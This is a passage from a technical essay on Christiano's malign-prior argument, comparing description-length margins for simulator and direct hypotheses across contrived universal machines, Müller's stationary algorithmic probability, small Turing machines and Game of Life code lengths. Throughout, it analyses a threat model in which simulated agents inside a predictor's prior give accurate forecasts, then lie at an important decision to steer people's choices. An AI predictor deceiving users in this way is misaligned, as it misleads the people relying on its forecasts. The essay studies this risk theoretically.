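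margin on V_S = K_U(D) + k.

The margin on U doesn't appear in this formula. With the invented lengths used earlier, 1,040 bits for D and 1,000 for S, the formula gives a margin of 1,040 bits at k = 0 and 1,140 at k = 100.

The data don't help the direct hypothesis either. If S has predicted every bit of x correctly, its share of the total weight is

1 / (1 + 2^(−k) · M_U(x)).

Since M_U(x) is at most 1, this share is at least one half at k = 0 and at least 99.9 per cent at k = 10, for any machine U. In practice it would be far higher, because M_U(x) is tiny for any stream that takes hundreds of bits to describe.

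At k = 0, V_S runs every program for U with one extra bit, but U needs an interpreter of at least 999 bits to run programs for V_S, because the designer has built S into V_S. The interpreter followed by the input 1 is a program for S on U, and no such program is shorter than 1,000 bits.

The designer can make the margin smaller by giving S a longer code. If the code for S is j + 1 bits and the code for U is one bit, the margin is 1,040 − j, for any j up to 1,000. At j = 1,000, the built-in code saves nothing and the margin is 40, as on U.

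Building in a short code for "intelligent agent", rather than for the whole of S, would help the direct program as well as the simulators, because the direct program could use the code to find the predictor in its own world. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* points out that if intelligence is hard-coded, pointing at the predictor directly is simpler than going through simulators. V_S doesn't help the direct program in this way, because its short code runs the whole of S and gives other programs no access to the parts.

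### The mirror machine

Now let V_D be the same machine with D in place of S. The input 1 runs the direct hypothesis, and 0 followed by k zeros calls U. The direct hypothesis has length 1, the simulator hypothesis has length K_U(S) + k + 1, and

margin on V_D = −(K_U(S) + k).

| Machine | Direct hypothesis | Simulator hypothesis | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1,040 bits | 1,000 bits | 40 |
| V_S, k = 0 | 1,041 bits | 1 bit | 1,040 |
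| V_S, k = 100 | 1,141 bits | 1 bit | 1,140 |
| V_D, k = 0 | 1 bit | 1,001 bits | −1,000 |
| V_D, k = 100 | 1 bit | 1,101 bits | −1,100 |

V_D protects against all simulators, including S. If D is deterministic and correct, no false bit can get a probability above 2^(−k), because every program except the built-in one has to go through U, and together these programs hold at most 2^(−k) times its weight. At k = 30, that limit is about one in a billion, even if simulators made up the whole of U's prior.

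A designer can make the simulators as improbable as she likes, but no choice of k reduces their weight to zero. S is an ordinary computation, so any universal machine can run it. The weight of S on V_D is at least 2^(−K_U(S)−k−1), which is positive for every finite k.

She also has to know D exactly, including the laws of physics, the initial conditions and the location of the camera. But D is the program that the predictor was supposed to help discover. If she already had it, she could run it to predict the future and wouldn't need induction. She couldn't identify D from past data alone, because S fits those data equally well, so she might build S into the machine by mistake.

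If her version of D is slightly wrong, the protection ends when that version makes its first wrong prediction. From then on, only programs that run through U have any weight, and the k + 1 bits cancel because all of these programs share them. If the corrected direct hypothesis is 1,040 bits long and S is 1,000, the odds return to 2^40 to 1 in favour of the simulators. A designer who knows only part of D, such as the laws of physics, could still build in that part, but the advantage would be smaller.

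The designer of V_S may need to know much less than the designer of V_D, who has to supply the data herself. If Christiano is right about what simulated civilisations would do, the designer of V_S needs only a simple universe with interested inhabitants and an output channel that they control. The inhabitants then work out whose data to copy. Xu suggests in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that they would look for predictors whose machine gives their own universe a short description, which is what V_S does. This difference between the designers depends on the disputed steps of Christiano's argument. If no civilisation would make the attempt unprompted, the designer of V_S would have to write the deception into the program, and she would need to know the data as well.

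### Why prediction keeps an invariance theorem and action does not

The prior from V_S assigns almost all its probability to a false answer at the moment of deviation, but the bound on prediction errors still applies. On U, the direct hypothesis has 1,040 bits, so the total probability that the predictor places on wrong bits is at most 721. On V_S with k = 100, the limit is 791. The simulators' false prediction adds about 1 to the total on V_S, and after that bit, V_S and U give identical predictions.

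This works because the data don't depend on the predictions, so they expose false ones. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a guarantee of the same kind for a predictor trained to imitate the universal prior of one machine and then tested on streams drawn from the prior of another. The change of machine adds an error of order c + 4^c · η, where c is the translation constant and η measures how imperfect the imitation is. The added error doesn't depend on the length of the stream, but for machines like V_S, c is at least 999. The factor 4^c is then at least about 10^601, and the guarantee is useless unless the imitation is practically perfect. The guarantee also holds only on average over streams, not for each one.

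An agent's actions affect which data it sees. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, and its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. But it does not necessarily learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Under the dogmatic prior, the false belief concerns only actions that the agent never takes, so no observation contradicts it and the loss it causes can grow without limit.

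Leike and Hutter illustrate this with an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right. Its average reward is about a third, well above a small ε, so an AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior follows π forever and does worse than random guessing, which gets half the bits right. The exception is an agent that cares only about the next reward. It succeeds at sequence prediction because it loses nothing by disobeying π when it can tell that π is about to guess wrong.

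*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that researchers had conjectured AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. The dogmatic prior is one of the counterexamples. Forcing the agent to explore would expose the false threat, but an agent that tries everything will also try the actions that lead to real disasters it cannot recover from. According to Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, an agent in an environment with such traps either falls into one or isn't guaranteed to become optimal.

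The malign-prior argument is about a predictor, but in Christiano's example people act on its predictions. In his review under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Wentworth notes that the guarantees for prediction fail for AIXI because its future data depend on what it does now. The same can happen with a human decision-maker. Suppose a company asks the predictor what would follow from each of two projects, and the simulators want it to choose the second. They can falsely predict that the first will fail and give an accurate forecast for the second. The company then chooses the second, sees that forecast come true, and never tests the false one. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* raises the possibility that a hypothesis with goals could make false predictions only about options that nobody is likely to choose. Christiano's point about decisions without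 feedback then applies.

### The triviality objection

If we assume that the predictor's world is computable, so that D exists, we can easily prove that some universal machine has a malign prior. We describe an artificial universe whose single inhabitant has a copy of D, prints the true stream until an important decision, and then lies. Putting this universe into V_S completes the proof, whether or not Christiano is right about civilisations that evolve by themselves. We can use V_D to prove just as easily that some universal machine has a benign prior. Neither proof requires knowing what D is, because a machine can exist even if no one is able to build it.

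Xu describes the Solomonoff prior as a collection of priors, one for each universal machine. Because the collection includes both V_S and V_D, "every universal prior is malign" and "every universal prior is benign" are both false, so neither is a prediction of the theory in the sense of *Realism about the external world*.

A critic could object that this makes the malign-prior argument empty. If the choice of machine can make any hypothesis win, the simulators' win reflects only that choice. The construction also works for hypotheses that don't involve simulators. Replacing S with "some zeros, then ones forever" turns V_S into a version of Neth's gruesome machine, on which a run of zeros makes a one look likely.

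The objection is correct about the unrestricted claim, but Christiano makes a different one. The designer of V_S picks the universe first and then builds a machine to suit it. Christiano assumes that somebody has already picked a machine without any simulators in mind, and claims that some universe with interested inhabitants will have a short description on it. Neither V_S nor V_D is evidence about this claim, because the designer fixed the outcome in both cases, for example by giving the simulators in V_S a one-bit code. The claim is informative about the world only if it is limited to a restricted class of machines, and the evidence for it has to come from margins on machines in that class.

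*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* notes that no class of machines suitable for induction can allow arbitrary weights. The lemma shows why, because a class that contains U and every machine made by mixing a hypothesis into U's prior contains both V_S and V_D, so no verdict about malignity holds throughout it. Requiring that the new machine need few extra bits to run U isn't enough, because at k = 0 V_S and V_D each need only one. A definition of a natural machine must therefore rule out even a single added instruction if that instruction runs the wrong program. Leike and Hutter mention requiring short interpreters in both directions, which would exclude V_S and V_D, but they object that this only moves the choice to the machine used for comparison. They also note that Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find natural machines from interpreter lengths was unsuccessful.

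## Attempts to define a natural machine

A definition of a natural machine would answer the triviality objection if it excluded V_S and V_D without mentioning simulators. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Marcus Hutter listed the search for natural Turing machines among the field's open problems in 2009, and there is still no agreed solution. A definition would also have to leave a class of machines on which the margin always has the same sign, which some proposals would fail to do even if they succeeded in every other respect.

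### Machines that simulate one another at random

The most ambitious attempt, Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, starts from a pair of machines much like U and V_S. The first is an ordinary machine, which gives a particular string of a million coin tosses a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). The second has that string built in, as V_S has S, and gives it a probability above one half. The second machine needs only one extra bit to simulate the first, but the first needs about a million bits to simulate the second. Müller hoped that contrived machines are always hard to simulate, so that someone putting a machine together at random would rarely get one.

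Müller turned this into a random walk. After reading one random bit, a universal machine behaves like some other machine that treats the remaining input as its whole input. At least one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, and the walk moves to that machine. If both bits lead to universal machines, a coin flip determines which one it moves to. An interpreter of n bits is a path of n steps, so the walk should rarely reach machines that need long interpreters. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would form a stationary distribution. Müller planned to use them as weights to average the machines' probabilities for each string.

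A walk with only three machines shows how this was meant to work. (The calculation is a derivation, not a published result.) Take U, V_S and V_D with k = 0, and let the walk jump from one to another with probability 2^(−length of the interpreter). Each contrived machine runs U at a cost of one bit, and we can suppose that U needs exactly 999 bits to run V_S and 1,039 to run V_D. In the long run, the walk jumps from U to V_S as often as it jumps back, so

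share of V_S · 2^(−1) = share of U · 2^(−999).

V_S therefore gets 2^(−998) of U's share, and by the same reasoning V_D gets 2^(−1,038). In the averaged prior, the simulator hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−1,000) from U and 2^(−999) from V_S, three times its weight on U alone. The direct hypothesis gets 2^(−1,040) from U and 2^(−1,039) from V_D, also three times its weight on U. Because the two contrived machines raise both weights by the same factor, the margin stays at 40 bits.

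With these three machines, the method fixes the sign of the margin, and the sign agrees with U's because both of the other machines contain U and the walk moves easily from them to U. If the walk included all universal machines, a stationary distribution would still give one averaged prior and therefore one sign, although Müller expects the machines' shares to be uncomputable in general.

### Why the walk never settles

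No stationary distribution exists on the set of all universal machines. Müller's proof uses a sequence of machines M_1, M_2, M_3 and so on. M_i reads a block of i bits. If they are all zeros it becomes an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it becomes M_(i+1). Every M_i is universal, because i zeros are enough to reach the ordinary machine, but a walk that arrives at M_i moves on to M_(i+1) with probability 1 − 2^(−i). Starting from M_1, the chance of continuing along the sequence forever is

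1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · 15/16 · … ≈ 0.289.

So the walk has at least a 29 per cent chance of never returning to M_1. Since every universal machine can reach every other, the standard theory of such walks then implies that each machine's long-run share is zero, so the shares can't add up to 1. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, since each machine mostly produces a slightly altered copy of itself. The machines on this path do very little computing, and print only a run of ones unless a block of zeros turns up.

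Müller makes the walk settle by restricting it to a smaller set of machines. He picks a string of at least two bits and a universal machine, and admits only machines that restart as the chosen machine whenever the string occurs in their input. With a two-bit string, the walk spends at least a quarter of its time at the chosen machine. This set has an averaged prior, and the margin has a definite sign under it. But someone has to choose the machine, and could choose a version of V_S or V_D.

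Even where the walk settles, it can still visit contrived machines often. Müller proves that the ratio between two machines' shares lies within limits set by the interpreters between them. The ratio of V_S's share to U's must lie between about 2^(−999) and 2, so the theorem would allow the walk to visit V_S about twice as often as U.

### Renaming the output

Müller's other proof explains the failure better. A machine can be renamed by applying to its output any computable rule that exchanges strings one for one, such as swapping all zeros and ones. If machine C can run machine D through some interpreter, the renamed C can run the renamed D through the same interpreter. Renaming therefore leaves the structure of the network of machines unchanged, so a unique stationary distribution would have to give each machine and its renamed version equal shares. But every machine has infinitely many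 renamed versions, and infinitely many equal positive shares can't add up to 1. Jonathan Lee later gave a similar, shorter proof.

The gruesome machine in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* can be a renamed machine of this kind. Neth writes a two-line Python program that prints zeros forever and a six-line one that prints ten zeros followed by ones. A machine could run ordinary programs but flip every bit of their output after the tenth. On this machine, the two-line program prints ten zeros followed by ones, and printing zeros forever takes the six-line program.

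Comparing the interpreters between the two machines doesn't show which one is odd, because the same string is the interpreter in both directions. Flipping the same bits twice restores the original output, so the string that makes the ordinary machine flip its output also makes the flipped machine behave normally.

We can use the same trick to reverse the margin. Suppose the simulators print exactly one false bit, at position n, and let U′ be the machine that runs U and flips bit n of the output. The simulators' 1,000-bit program then prints the true stream, and the 1,040-bit program that printed the true stream on U now prints the false one, so the margin on U′ is −40 bits. This derivation holds the simulators' behaviour fixed. If they expected the flip, they could print the true bit at position n, and U′ would change it to the false one.

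A definition that treated U and U′ alike would therefore not help settle the margin or make predictions. Suppose a set of machines has a stationary distribution and contains, for every machine in it, the version that flips bit n. Müller's theorem on renaming then implies that the true string of n bits and the same string with a false last bit are equally probable, so the simulators' false prediction would get even odds. If the set allowed flips at every position, all strings of the same length would be equally probable, and the predictor would never learn anything from its data. Induction needs some preference among renamed machines, and anyone defining naturalness would have to justify that preference.

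Müller concludes that no method can completely remove the dependence on the machine. He gives the example of a physicist who wants to measure the complexity of the state of a box of gas. The physicist has to write the state as a string, and could put the positions or the velocities first, in various data formats. Any two such encodings differ by a computable renaming, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them. Müller thinks this ambiguity will make every attempt to remove the constants fail, but he does not prove this for all possible methods. Neth has a similar worry about how to encode the state of the stock market as bits, but sets it aside.

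A choice of encoding changes the margin only if it affects the two hypotheses differently. A direct program and a simulator program must both print the camera's data in the same format, so any conversion routine they share cancels out, as the interpreter does on machine W.

In an online discussion of Müller's paper, *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, a commenter objected that treating all renamings alike is too strict, because we shouldn't expect the world to look the same from a needlessly complicated machine. The commenter suggested giving the renamings different probabilities and calculating these together with the machines' weights, but had no formal method. This seems the right part of Müller's argument to question, since most people would say that the rule "flip bit 982,093" is more complicated than no rule. But a measure of a renaming's complexity would also depend on a machine.

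### Short interpreters to and from a standard machine

A less ambitious proposal is to fix a standard machine and admit only machines that are close to it. Leike and Hutter trace the idea to Hutter's 2005 book, where he requires a short interpreter for running the new machine on the standard one. They also require a short interpreter for running the standard machine on the new one. The purpose is to exclude machines on which a very complicated and unusual environment has a very short program.

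If both interpreters are at most b bits long, the margin on any admitted machine is within 2b bits of the margin on the standard machine. The margin therefore has the same sign on every admitted machine whenever the standard margin is larger than 2b in magnitude. If U is the standard machine, with its invented margin of 40 bits, b would have to be less than 20, which is less than three characters of text. With a margin of 1,000 bits, any b below 500 would be small enough.

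The table gives the interpreter lengths for the contrived machines, where g is the length of the routine that flips bit n. g must be at least 40 bits, because U′ moves the margin by 80 bits and two interpreters of length g can shift it by at most 2g.

| Machine | Bits for U to run it | Bits for it to run U | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| V_S, k = 0 | at least 999 | 1 | 1,040 |
| V_D, k = 0 | at least 1,039 | 1 | −1,000 |
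| U′ | g | g | −40 |

A limit of 100 bits in each direction excludes V_S and V_D. If the flipping routine takes 60 bits, the same limit allows both U and U′, which give different signs.

The proposal is also better at keeping out complicated additions than simple ones. The dogmatic prior can pass if the policy it enforces is simple, such as doing nothing. In the malign-prior argument, the simulators' universe is supposed to be simple. Suppose its laws take 80 bits to describe on U. A machine with these laws built in could save the simulators nearly 80 bits, while U would need little more than 80 bits to run it. Such a machine would pass the 100-bit test and could put the simulators ahead if they were 50 bits behind on U.

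V_S illustrates Leike and Hutter's objection that the proposal only moves the choice to the standard machine. If somebody takes V_S as the standard, the 100-bit limit excludes U. We can use the test to show that two machines are far apart, but not to decide which should be the standard. Looking at which machine is easier to simulate doesn't help, because we can apply Müller's construction to any machine. For example, V_S looks like the natural machine when compared with one that runs V_S after a 1 and prints a million random bits after a 0.

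One way to avoid choosing a standard is to measure each machine against all the others. In the discussion of Müller's paper, participants noted that his walk penalises machines that are hard to simulate but not machines that are bad at simulating others. A commenter proposed a score that penalises both. Each pair of machines gets the value 2^(−d), where d is the combined length of the interpreters for simulating each machine on the other. A machine's score is the sum of these values over all its pairs.

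The scores are finite, but they add up to infinity over all machines, so nobody can turn them into probabilities. A machine can also score highly for reasons that, as the commenter granted, have little to do with the computing power people want in a reference machine. The commenter's example scores close to the maximum of 3. It moves easily among many internal states and returns to its starting state in at most two bits, so most of its score comes from simulating variants of itself. A ranking of this kind might show which of two machines is more central, but without weights that add up to 1 it gives no averaged prior, and so no margin.

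According to Leike and Hutter, Peter Sunehag and Hutter anticipated in 2014 that a bad choice of machine could have drastic consequences. Leike and Hutter hope that their own bad machines can guide the search for a definition of a natural machine, since any good definition should class them as unnatural. This is a reasonable test for a definition, but excluding those machines doesn't determine the sign of the margin on the rest.

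### Averaging over all machines

If no machine is special, it may seem fair to use all of them. Give each universal machine U_i a positive weight H(U_i), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and average their priors:

M_H(x) = sum over i of H(U_i) · M_{U_i}(x).

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves that the priors one can form by averaging are exactly the universal priors of single machines. The theorem covers any list of computably approximable priors that includes all the universal ones, with any positive weights that an algorithm can approximate from below.

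One direction follows in the same way as the lemma behind V_S, since multiplying out the double sum gives every hypothesis a positive weight.

The other direction matters more here. Let M be the universal prior of any single machine, and let A be some average over all machines. A is itself one of the hypotheses in M, where it has a positive weight. Take a number δ smaller than this weight, remove δ · A from M, and rescale what is left to get another universal prior, M*. Then

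M = (1 − δ) · M* + δ · A.

M* belongs to some universal machine, so the right side is an average in which every universal machine has a positive weight. The priors of V_S and V_D are therefore both averages over all universal machines. The proof shows that the weights exist but not how to find them.

It follows that averaging by itself cannot fix the sign of the margin. Suppose that nearly all the weight belongs to V_S and V_D with k = 0, in the proportions a and 1 − a. The simulator hypothesis then has a weight of about a/2 and the direct hypothesis about (1 − a)/2, so the simulators lead by

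log2(a / (1 − a)) bits.

Choosing a machine now amounts to choosing weights. Equal weights give a margin of zero, and weights of 999 to 1 give a margin of about 10 bits in favour of the side with the larger weight.

Giving all machines equal weight would be neutral, but it is impossible because there are infinitely many of them, so the weights have to fall towards zero along some list. The usual ordering, by the length of each machine's description, requires a reference machine. Averaging over different sets of weights does not help, because each set gives a universal prior and, by the same theorem, the average of these priors is also a universal prior.

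*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proposes learning the machines' weights from data. Each observed sequence updates these weights in the same way that data update the weights of hypotheses. The total extra loss compared with the true source has the same kind of bound, so the average extra loss per sequence approaches zero as the number of sequences grows.

This works for machines that predict the collection badly. It doesn't separate V_S from V_D, because each gives a probability of at least one half to any data that their built-in programs both predict correctly. For a stream that takes hundreds of bits to describe on U, both probabilities are almost exactly one half, so the ratio of their weights hardly changes. Only sequences in which the simulators have already deviated would tell the two machines apart. (Drawing one machine at random and hiding it from the simulators is a different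 defence, because it relies on their ignorance.)

### Is simplicity objective?

Neth's difficulty with gruesome machines goes back to Goodman, who pointed out that "green" is simpler than "grue" only for someone whose language treats green as basic. A universal machine's built-in instructions are like the basic words of a language. Solomonoff's theory was meant to turn Occam's razor into mathematics, but the mathematics doesn't determine which machine to use, which raises the question of whether complexity is subjective.

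A defender could reply that the running time of a sorting algorithm also depends on the machine, and nobody calls running times subjective. The comparison holds for how running time grows with the length of the list, which computer scientists can describe without naming a computer because constant factors don't affect the growth rate. But which of two algorithms sorts a particular list of ten items first can depend on the computer. The margin compares two particular programs, so constants matter to it too.

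Another answer is realism about simplicity, the view that some machines are objectively simpler than others and that sufficiently intelligent beings anywhere would come to agree on which. If realism is true, the objective standard might identify a single machine, which would fix the sign. It might instead identify a class of machines with short interpreters for one another, which would fix the sign if the margin is large enough.

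The realist can't define a simple machine as one with a short description, because the length of the description depends on the choice of another machine. The standard has to come from outside the theory, and at present the only candidate is intuition. Human intuitions about simplicity developed in one world and may reflect how human brains process information about it. Agreement among people is therefore only weak evidence that other intelligent beings would agree, but it still counts against machines like V_S, which hardly anyone would call simple.

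Someone might instead choose the machine by looking at the world. The known laws of physics seem to fit into a fairly short Python program, which might be a reason to trust machines that resemble Python. But a prior is supposed to represent what to believe before seeing the evidence. If people may choose it afterwards, they can make any prediction probable by giving it a short code. They also cannot use past evidence to decide between V_S and V_D.

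Some people give up on objectivity and treat the choice of machine as a matter of values. On this view, giving a universe a short program means caring more about what happens there, not believing that it is more likely to exist. The sign of the margin would then depend on what the chooser cares about, and someone who cared mainly about the camera's world could adopt a machine like V_D without making a factual mistake. This view is hard to accept for someone who uses the predictor to learn what the camera will record next, because the answer doesn't depend on how much they care about it.

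## Small Turing machines, cellular automata and short programming languages

Some machines were clearly not built to help or handicap simulators, even if nobody can say exactly what makes a machine natural. Computer scientists have competed since the 1950s to find the smallest universal Turing machine, and programmers compete to write familiar programs in as few characters as possible. If the margin had the same sign on every machine and language from these contests, the lack of a definition of "natural" would matter much less.

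A small machine can serve as the reference machine, and the two hypotheses being compared are then programs for it. It can also be the universe inside a simulator program, in which case its instruction table adds to the simulators' description length.

### Universes with two to four states

In his 2016 post, Christiano guessed that Turing machines with only 2 to 4 states can probably contain rich universes hospitable to life, and that cellular automata offer similarly simple universes. He therefore supposed that a few tens of bits might be enough to specify the simulators.

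The number of states is a poor measure of size, because a machine with few states can have many symbols. A Turing machine's table has one entry for each pair of state and symbol, and each entry gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state. With m states and n symbols, the table therefore takes

m · n · log2(2 · m · n) bits.

Specifying the transition table of a two-symbol Turing machine takes 12 bits for two states and 32 bits for four. With 18 symbols and two states, it takes 222 bits.

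*The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) surveys the smallest known universal machines and the proofs that some sizes are too small. If one table entry is reserved for halting, no machine with two symbols and two or three states is universal. The smallest known two-symbol machine that works on an ordinary blank tape has 15 states. Smaller tables need a tape prepared in advance. The table below applies the formula to several of the smallest known machines.

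| States | Symbols | Size of table | Tape around the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 22 bits | a pattern that need not repeat |
| 2 | 4 | 32 bits | a repeated word on each side |
| 3 | 3 | 38 bits | a repeated word on each side |
| 6 | 2 | 55 bits | a repeated word on each side |
| 4 | 5 | 106 bits | a repeated word on one side |
| 4 | 6 | 134 bits | blank |
| 15 | 2 | 177 bits | blank |
| 2 | 18 | 222 bits | blank |

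*Small weakly universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2007) presents the machines with a repeated word on each side. All three simulate Rule 110, a cellular automaton with a single row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify the rule. For Rule 110 they are 01101110, which is 110 in binary.

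Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal. His construction sends moving patterns through a background that repeats every 14 cells, and their collisions carry out the computation. The words repeated to the left and right of the input encode much of what the computation needs, including the program of the system that Rule 110 simulates. An eight-bit rule or a 32-bit table is therefore only part of the description of such a universe, which must also include the words on the tape unless the reference machine supplies them.

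The first row of the table is a machine that Stephen Wolfram proposed. Liudmila Pavlotskaya, one of the earlier researchers in the field, claimed without publishing a proof that no machine of this size is universal. Her claim is compatible with the proof that Wolfram's machine is universal, because she assumed an entry for halting in the machine's table, whereas the proof uses a looser definition of universality that allows starting tapes with no repeating pattern. For this reason, Neary and Woods warn that nobody can claim to have found the smallest universal program without first stating the model precisely. Anyone proposing the smallest universal machine as the natural reference machine would have to choose among these definitions.

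### From universality to inhabitants

A proof of universality shows that, for every computation, some starting tape makes the machine carry it out. Christiano's guess also requires that agents arise from a starting tape that is short to describe or typical of random tapes. No one has proved this for Rule 110, the Game of Life or any of the machines in the table.

Langton's ant illustrates the gap. The ant moves on a grid of black and white cells, turns one way on white and the other way on black, and flips the colour of each cell as it leaves. With two symbols and four states, one for each direction it can face, it falls within Christiano's range. It is universal if the grid starts with a suitable infinite pattern. On an empty grid, it wanders irregularly for about 10,000 steps and then repeats the same 104-step cycle forever.

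Universality does put an upper limit on the number of bits needed to specify agents. If some other universe contains agents and takes 500 bits to describe, a universal cellular automaton can simulate it with a program of 500 bits plus an interpreter. This is just the invariance theorem, and it doesn't give the agents a shorter description than they had in the universe where they first arose.

An infinite random row contains every finite pattern somewhere, including any that would grow into a civilisation. If such a pattern has n bits, it appears about once in every 2^n positions, so a program that reads the civilisation's output needs about n bits to say where to look, as many as it would need to write the pattern down. A random start therefore saves bits only if the civilisation survives the debris around it and spreads to a large share of all positions. (This calculation is a derivation,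 not a published result.) Christiano expects civilisations to expand in this way, but nobody has seen anything similar in a small cellular automaton.

Even universality is hard to establish. Wolfram (2007) writes in *simple turing machines universality encodings etc* that the only way to find out how common it is among simple machines is to settle the question one machine at a time. Proving that a machine evolves agents would presumably be much harder, since there is no agreed formal definition of an agent.

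Christiano's guess could still be right. Very small machines can behave in complicated ways. Some with fewer states and symbols than any known standard universal machine carry out iterations of the unsolved 3x + 1 problem. The argument also needs only one suitable universe among many candidates. But the "few tens of bits" rest on intuition about what small machines can do. In a later story written to illustrate the argument, Christiano imagined a civilisation whose physics is a Turing machine with 22 states. With two symbols on one tape, that machine's table would take 284 bits. He didn't offer 22 as an estimate, but a 22-state table takes over 250 bits more than a 4-state one, and no proof supports either figure.

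### Constants in bits for LISP

Programming languages are easier to use as reference machines than bare Turing machines. Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, designed a small dialect of LISP to calculate the constants in his theorems exactly. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, the description length of an n-bit string is at most 2n + 140 bits. The 140 bits are a program of 20 seven-bit characters that reads a string in which every bit appears twice.

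In the alternative version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, the constant is 168. The program is the same, except that it twice calls a function by writing (f) instead of f, which adds four characters. A second constant, for a code that is more compact for long strings, rises from 441 to 525. In the book version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, where the program appears in an expanded notation, the first constant is 469.

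The same short routine takes 140, 168 or 469 bits in three dialects by one author, none of which looks contrived. The extra brackets add 14 bits to every call of this kind. If the direct hypothesis made ten more such calls than the simulator hypothesis, changing f to (f) would move the margin by 140 bits in favour of the simulators. As with the tenfold Python, an interpreter for the other dialect caps the penalty, but the cap is no lower than the length of that interpreter.

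Self-interpreters can be short in such languages. Chaitin's universal machine takes 26 characters, or 182 bits, in the version of LISP used in the book. It is this short because the language already has an instruction that evaluates programs, like exec in Python, so the figure is little help in estimating how many bits the same machine would take in a language without that instruction.

Lambda calculus, which builds every program out of functions applied to functions, is the usual candidate for a language with nothing arbitrary in it. *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT* recounts that Chaitin thought it simpler and more elegant than LISP but too slow to use. John Tromp responded by creating binary lambda calculus, in which the bits 00 open a function and a number n, used in place of a name, refers to the variable of the nth enclosing function. Tromp's programs aren't self-delimiting,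 and he fixes this by changing how the machine handles output instead of restricting which programs are valid. So even a language this sparse leaves its designer choices about input and output that can change description lengths.

### The Game of Life in four languages

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the most specific published estimate of how long a program for the simulators' universe must be. Xu takes the Game of Life as a rough lower limit on the complexity of a universe that could contain agents. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have implemented it in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. The programmer who wrote the 96-byte version told Xu that the 6-byte one contains closer to 4 bytes of information.

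The program also needs a starting pattern. The smallest pattern known to grow forever has ten live cells, and a pattern of 12 cells copies itself in HighLife, a variant of the game. From this, Xu guesses that an 8-by-8 square of cells can hold a pattern that leads to intelligent life. Any pattern in that square can be written in 64 bits, or 8 bytes. A sampling rule such as "read this cell every so many ticks" takes perhaps 2 bytes, because the program can use whatever large number is easiest to state.

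| Game of Life | With pattern and sampling rule | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bytes | 16 bytes | 128 |
| 32 bytes | 42 bytes | 336 |
| 39 bytes | 49 bytes | 392 |
| 96 bytes | 106 bytes | 848 |

Xu uses the first row, arguing that simulators can concentrate on predictors whose language suits them. His final range for a universe with agents is 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits).

The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. An 8 by 8 square has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible patterns, and nobody knows whether any of them leads to life. Patterns that grow forever or copy themselves are far simpler than agents that study physics. If life needed a 20 by 20 square, the pattern would take 400 bits and the total in the first row would be 464 bits. Christiano later called the Game of Life an extremely unnatural physics to expect from a prior based on Turing machines, so it may not be typical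 of the universes his argument relies on.

The languages differ by up to 90 bytes, or 720 bits. For comparison, Xu suggests that simulators gain a factor of a million to a billion by ignoring predictors on unsuitable machines, and another factor of a thousand by ignoring unimportant decisions. Together these advantages are worth 30 to 40 bits, about a twentieth of the largest difference between the languages.

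Counting bytes may exaggerate the difference. If the 96-byte program uses only the 95 printable characters, a better encoding would need about 6.6 bits per character, or 631 bits. That would still be about 600 bits more than the shortest version, counted at 4 bytes. The winning entries in these contests are also only the shortest programs anyone has found, so the true description lengths could be smaller, and the difference between them could be smaller or larger.

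If one hypothesis is 90 bytes shorter than another, the odds favor it by 2^720 to 1, even when each takes about a million bytes. The 90 bytes therefore still matter if an important decision comes with at least a megabyte of observations, as Xu estimates, although they are a tiny fraction of that data.

### How much of the difference the direct hypothesis shares

The 720 bits affect the margin only to the extent that they apply to one hypothesis and not the other. Nobody has written the direct program in any of these languages, so we can't complete the comparison, but we can calculate how much of the difference would have to cancel.

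Suppose that simulators in the Game of Life are ahead by 40 bits in the 6-byte language, and that we switch to the 96-byte language. Their program grows by 720 bits. If f is the fraction of this increase that the direct program shares, the new margin is

40 − 720 · (1 − f).

It stays positive only if f is more than about 0.944. The simulators keep their lead if the direct program also grows by at least 681 bits, but not if it grows by only 679.

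Whether this is plausible depends on why the short version is short. The rule of the Game of Life is itself short. A cell's next value depends on whether it is alive and how many of its neighbours are, from zero to eight. That makes 18 cases, so 18 bits specify the rule among all rules of this kind. Most of a 96-byte program must therefore do other work, such as storing a grid, looping over it and counting neighbours.

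If the terse language saves space on arrays and loops, most of the saving cancels out. The direct program might even save more, because it is probably longer and uses more of them. If the language has a command that is useful only for the Game of Life, the direct program gains nothing from it. A command that adds up the neighbours of every cell falls between these two cases. It would help with the Game of Life and many simple physical models, but less with the quantum fields of known physics, which require complex numbers and large matrices.

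It would be surprising if two programs for such different universes shared more than 94 per cent of the effect of a change in language, although a margin of several hundred bits would hold even if they shared much less. The table shows that a 40-bit margin is too small to rely on when switching between languages that programmers use, though it doesn't show that the margin reverses between these languages.

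### Guessing the output rule

The figures so far allow 2 bytes for the output channel. In a reply to Christiano, Michael Cohen argued that simulators would find this part much harder, and his argument depends on a particular machine design.

Cohen treats the universal prior as a mixture of Turing machines in which a machine's weight depends only on its number of states. Each machine has an input tape that supplies random bits, several work tapes, and an output tape that it can write to but not read. The simulated universe exists on the work tapes. Nothing written on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants cannot observe what their machine prints and might know nothing about it even if they knew their physics perfectly.

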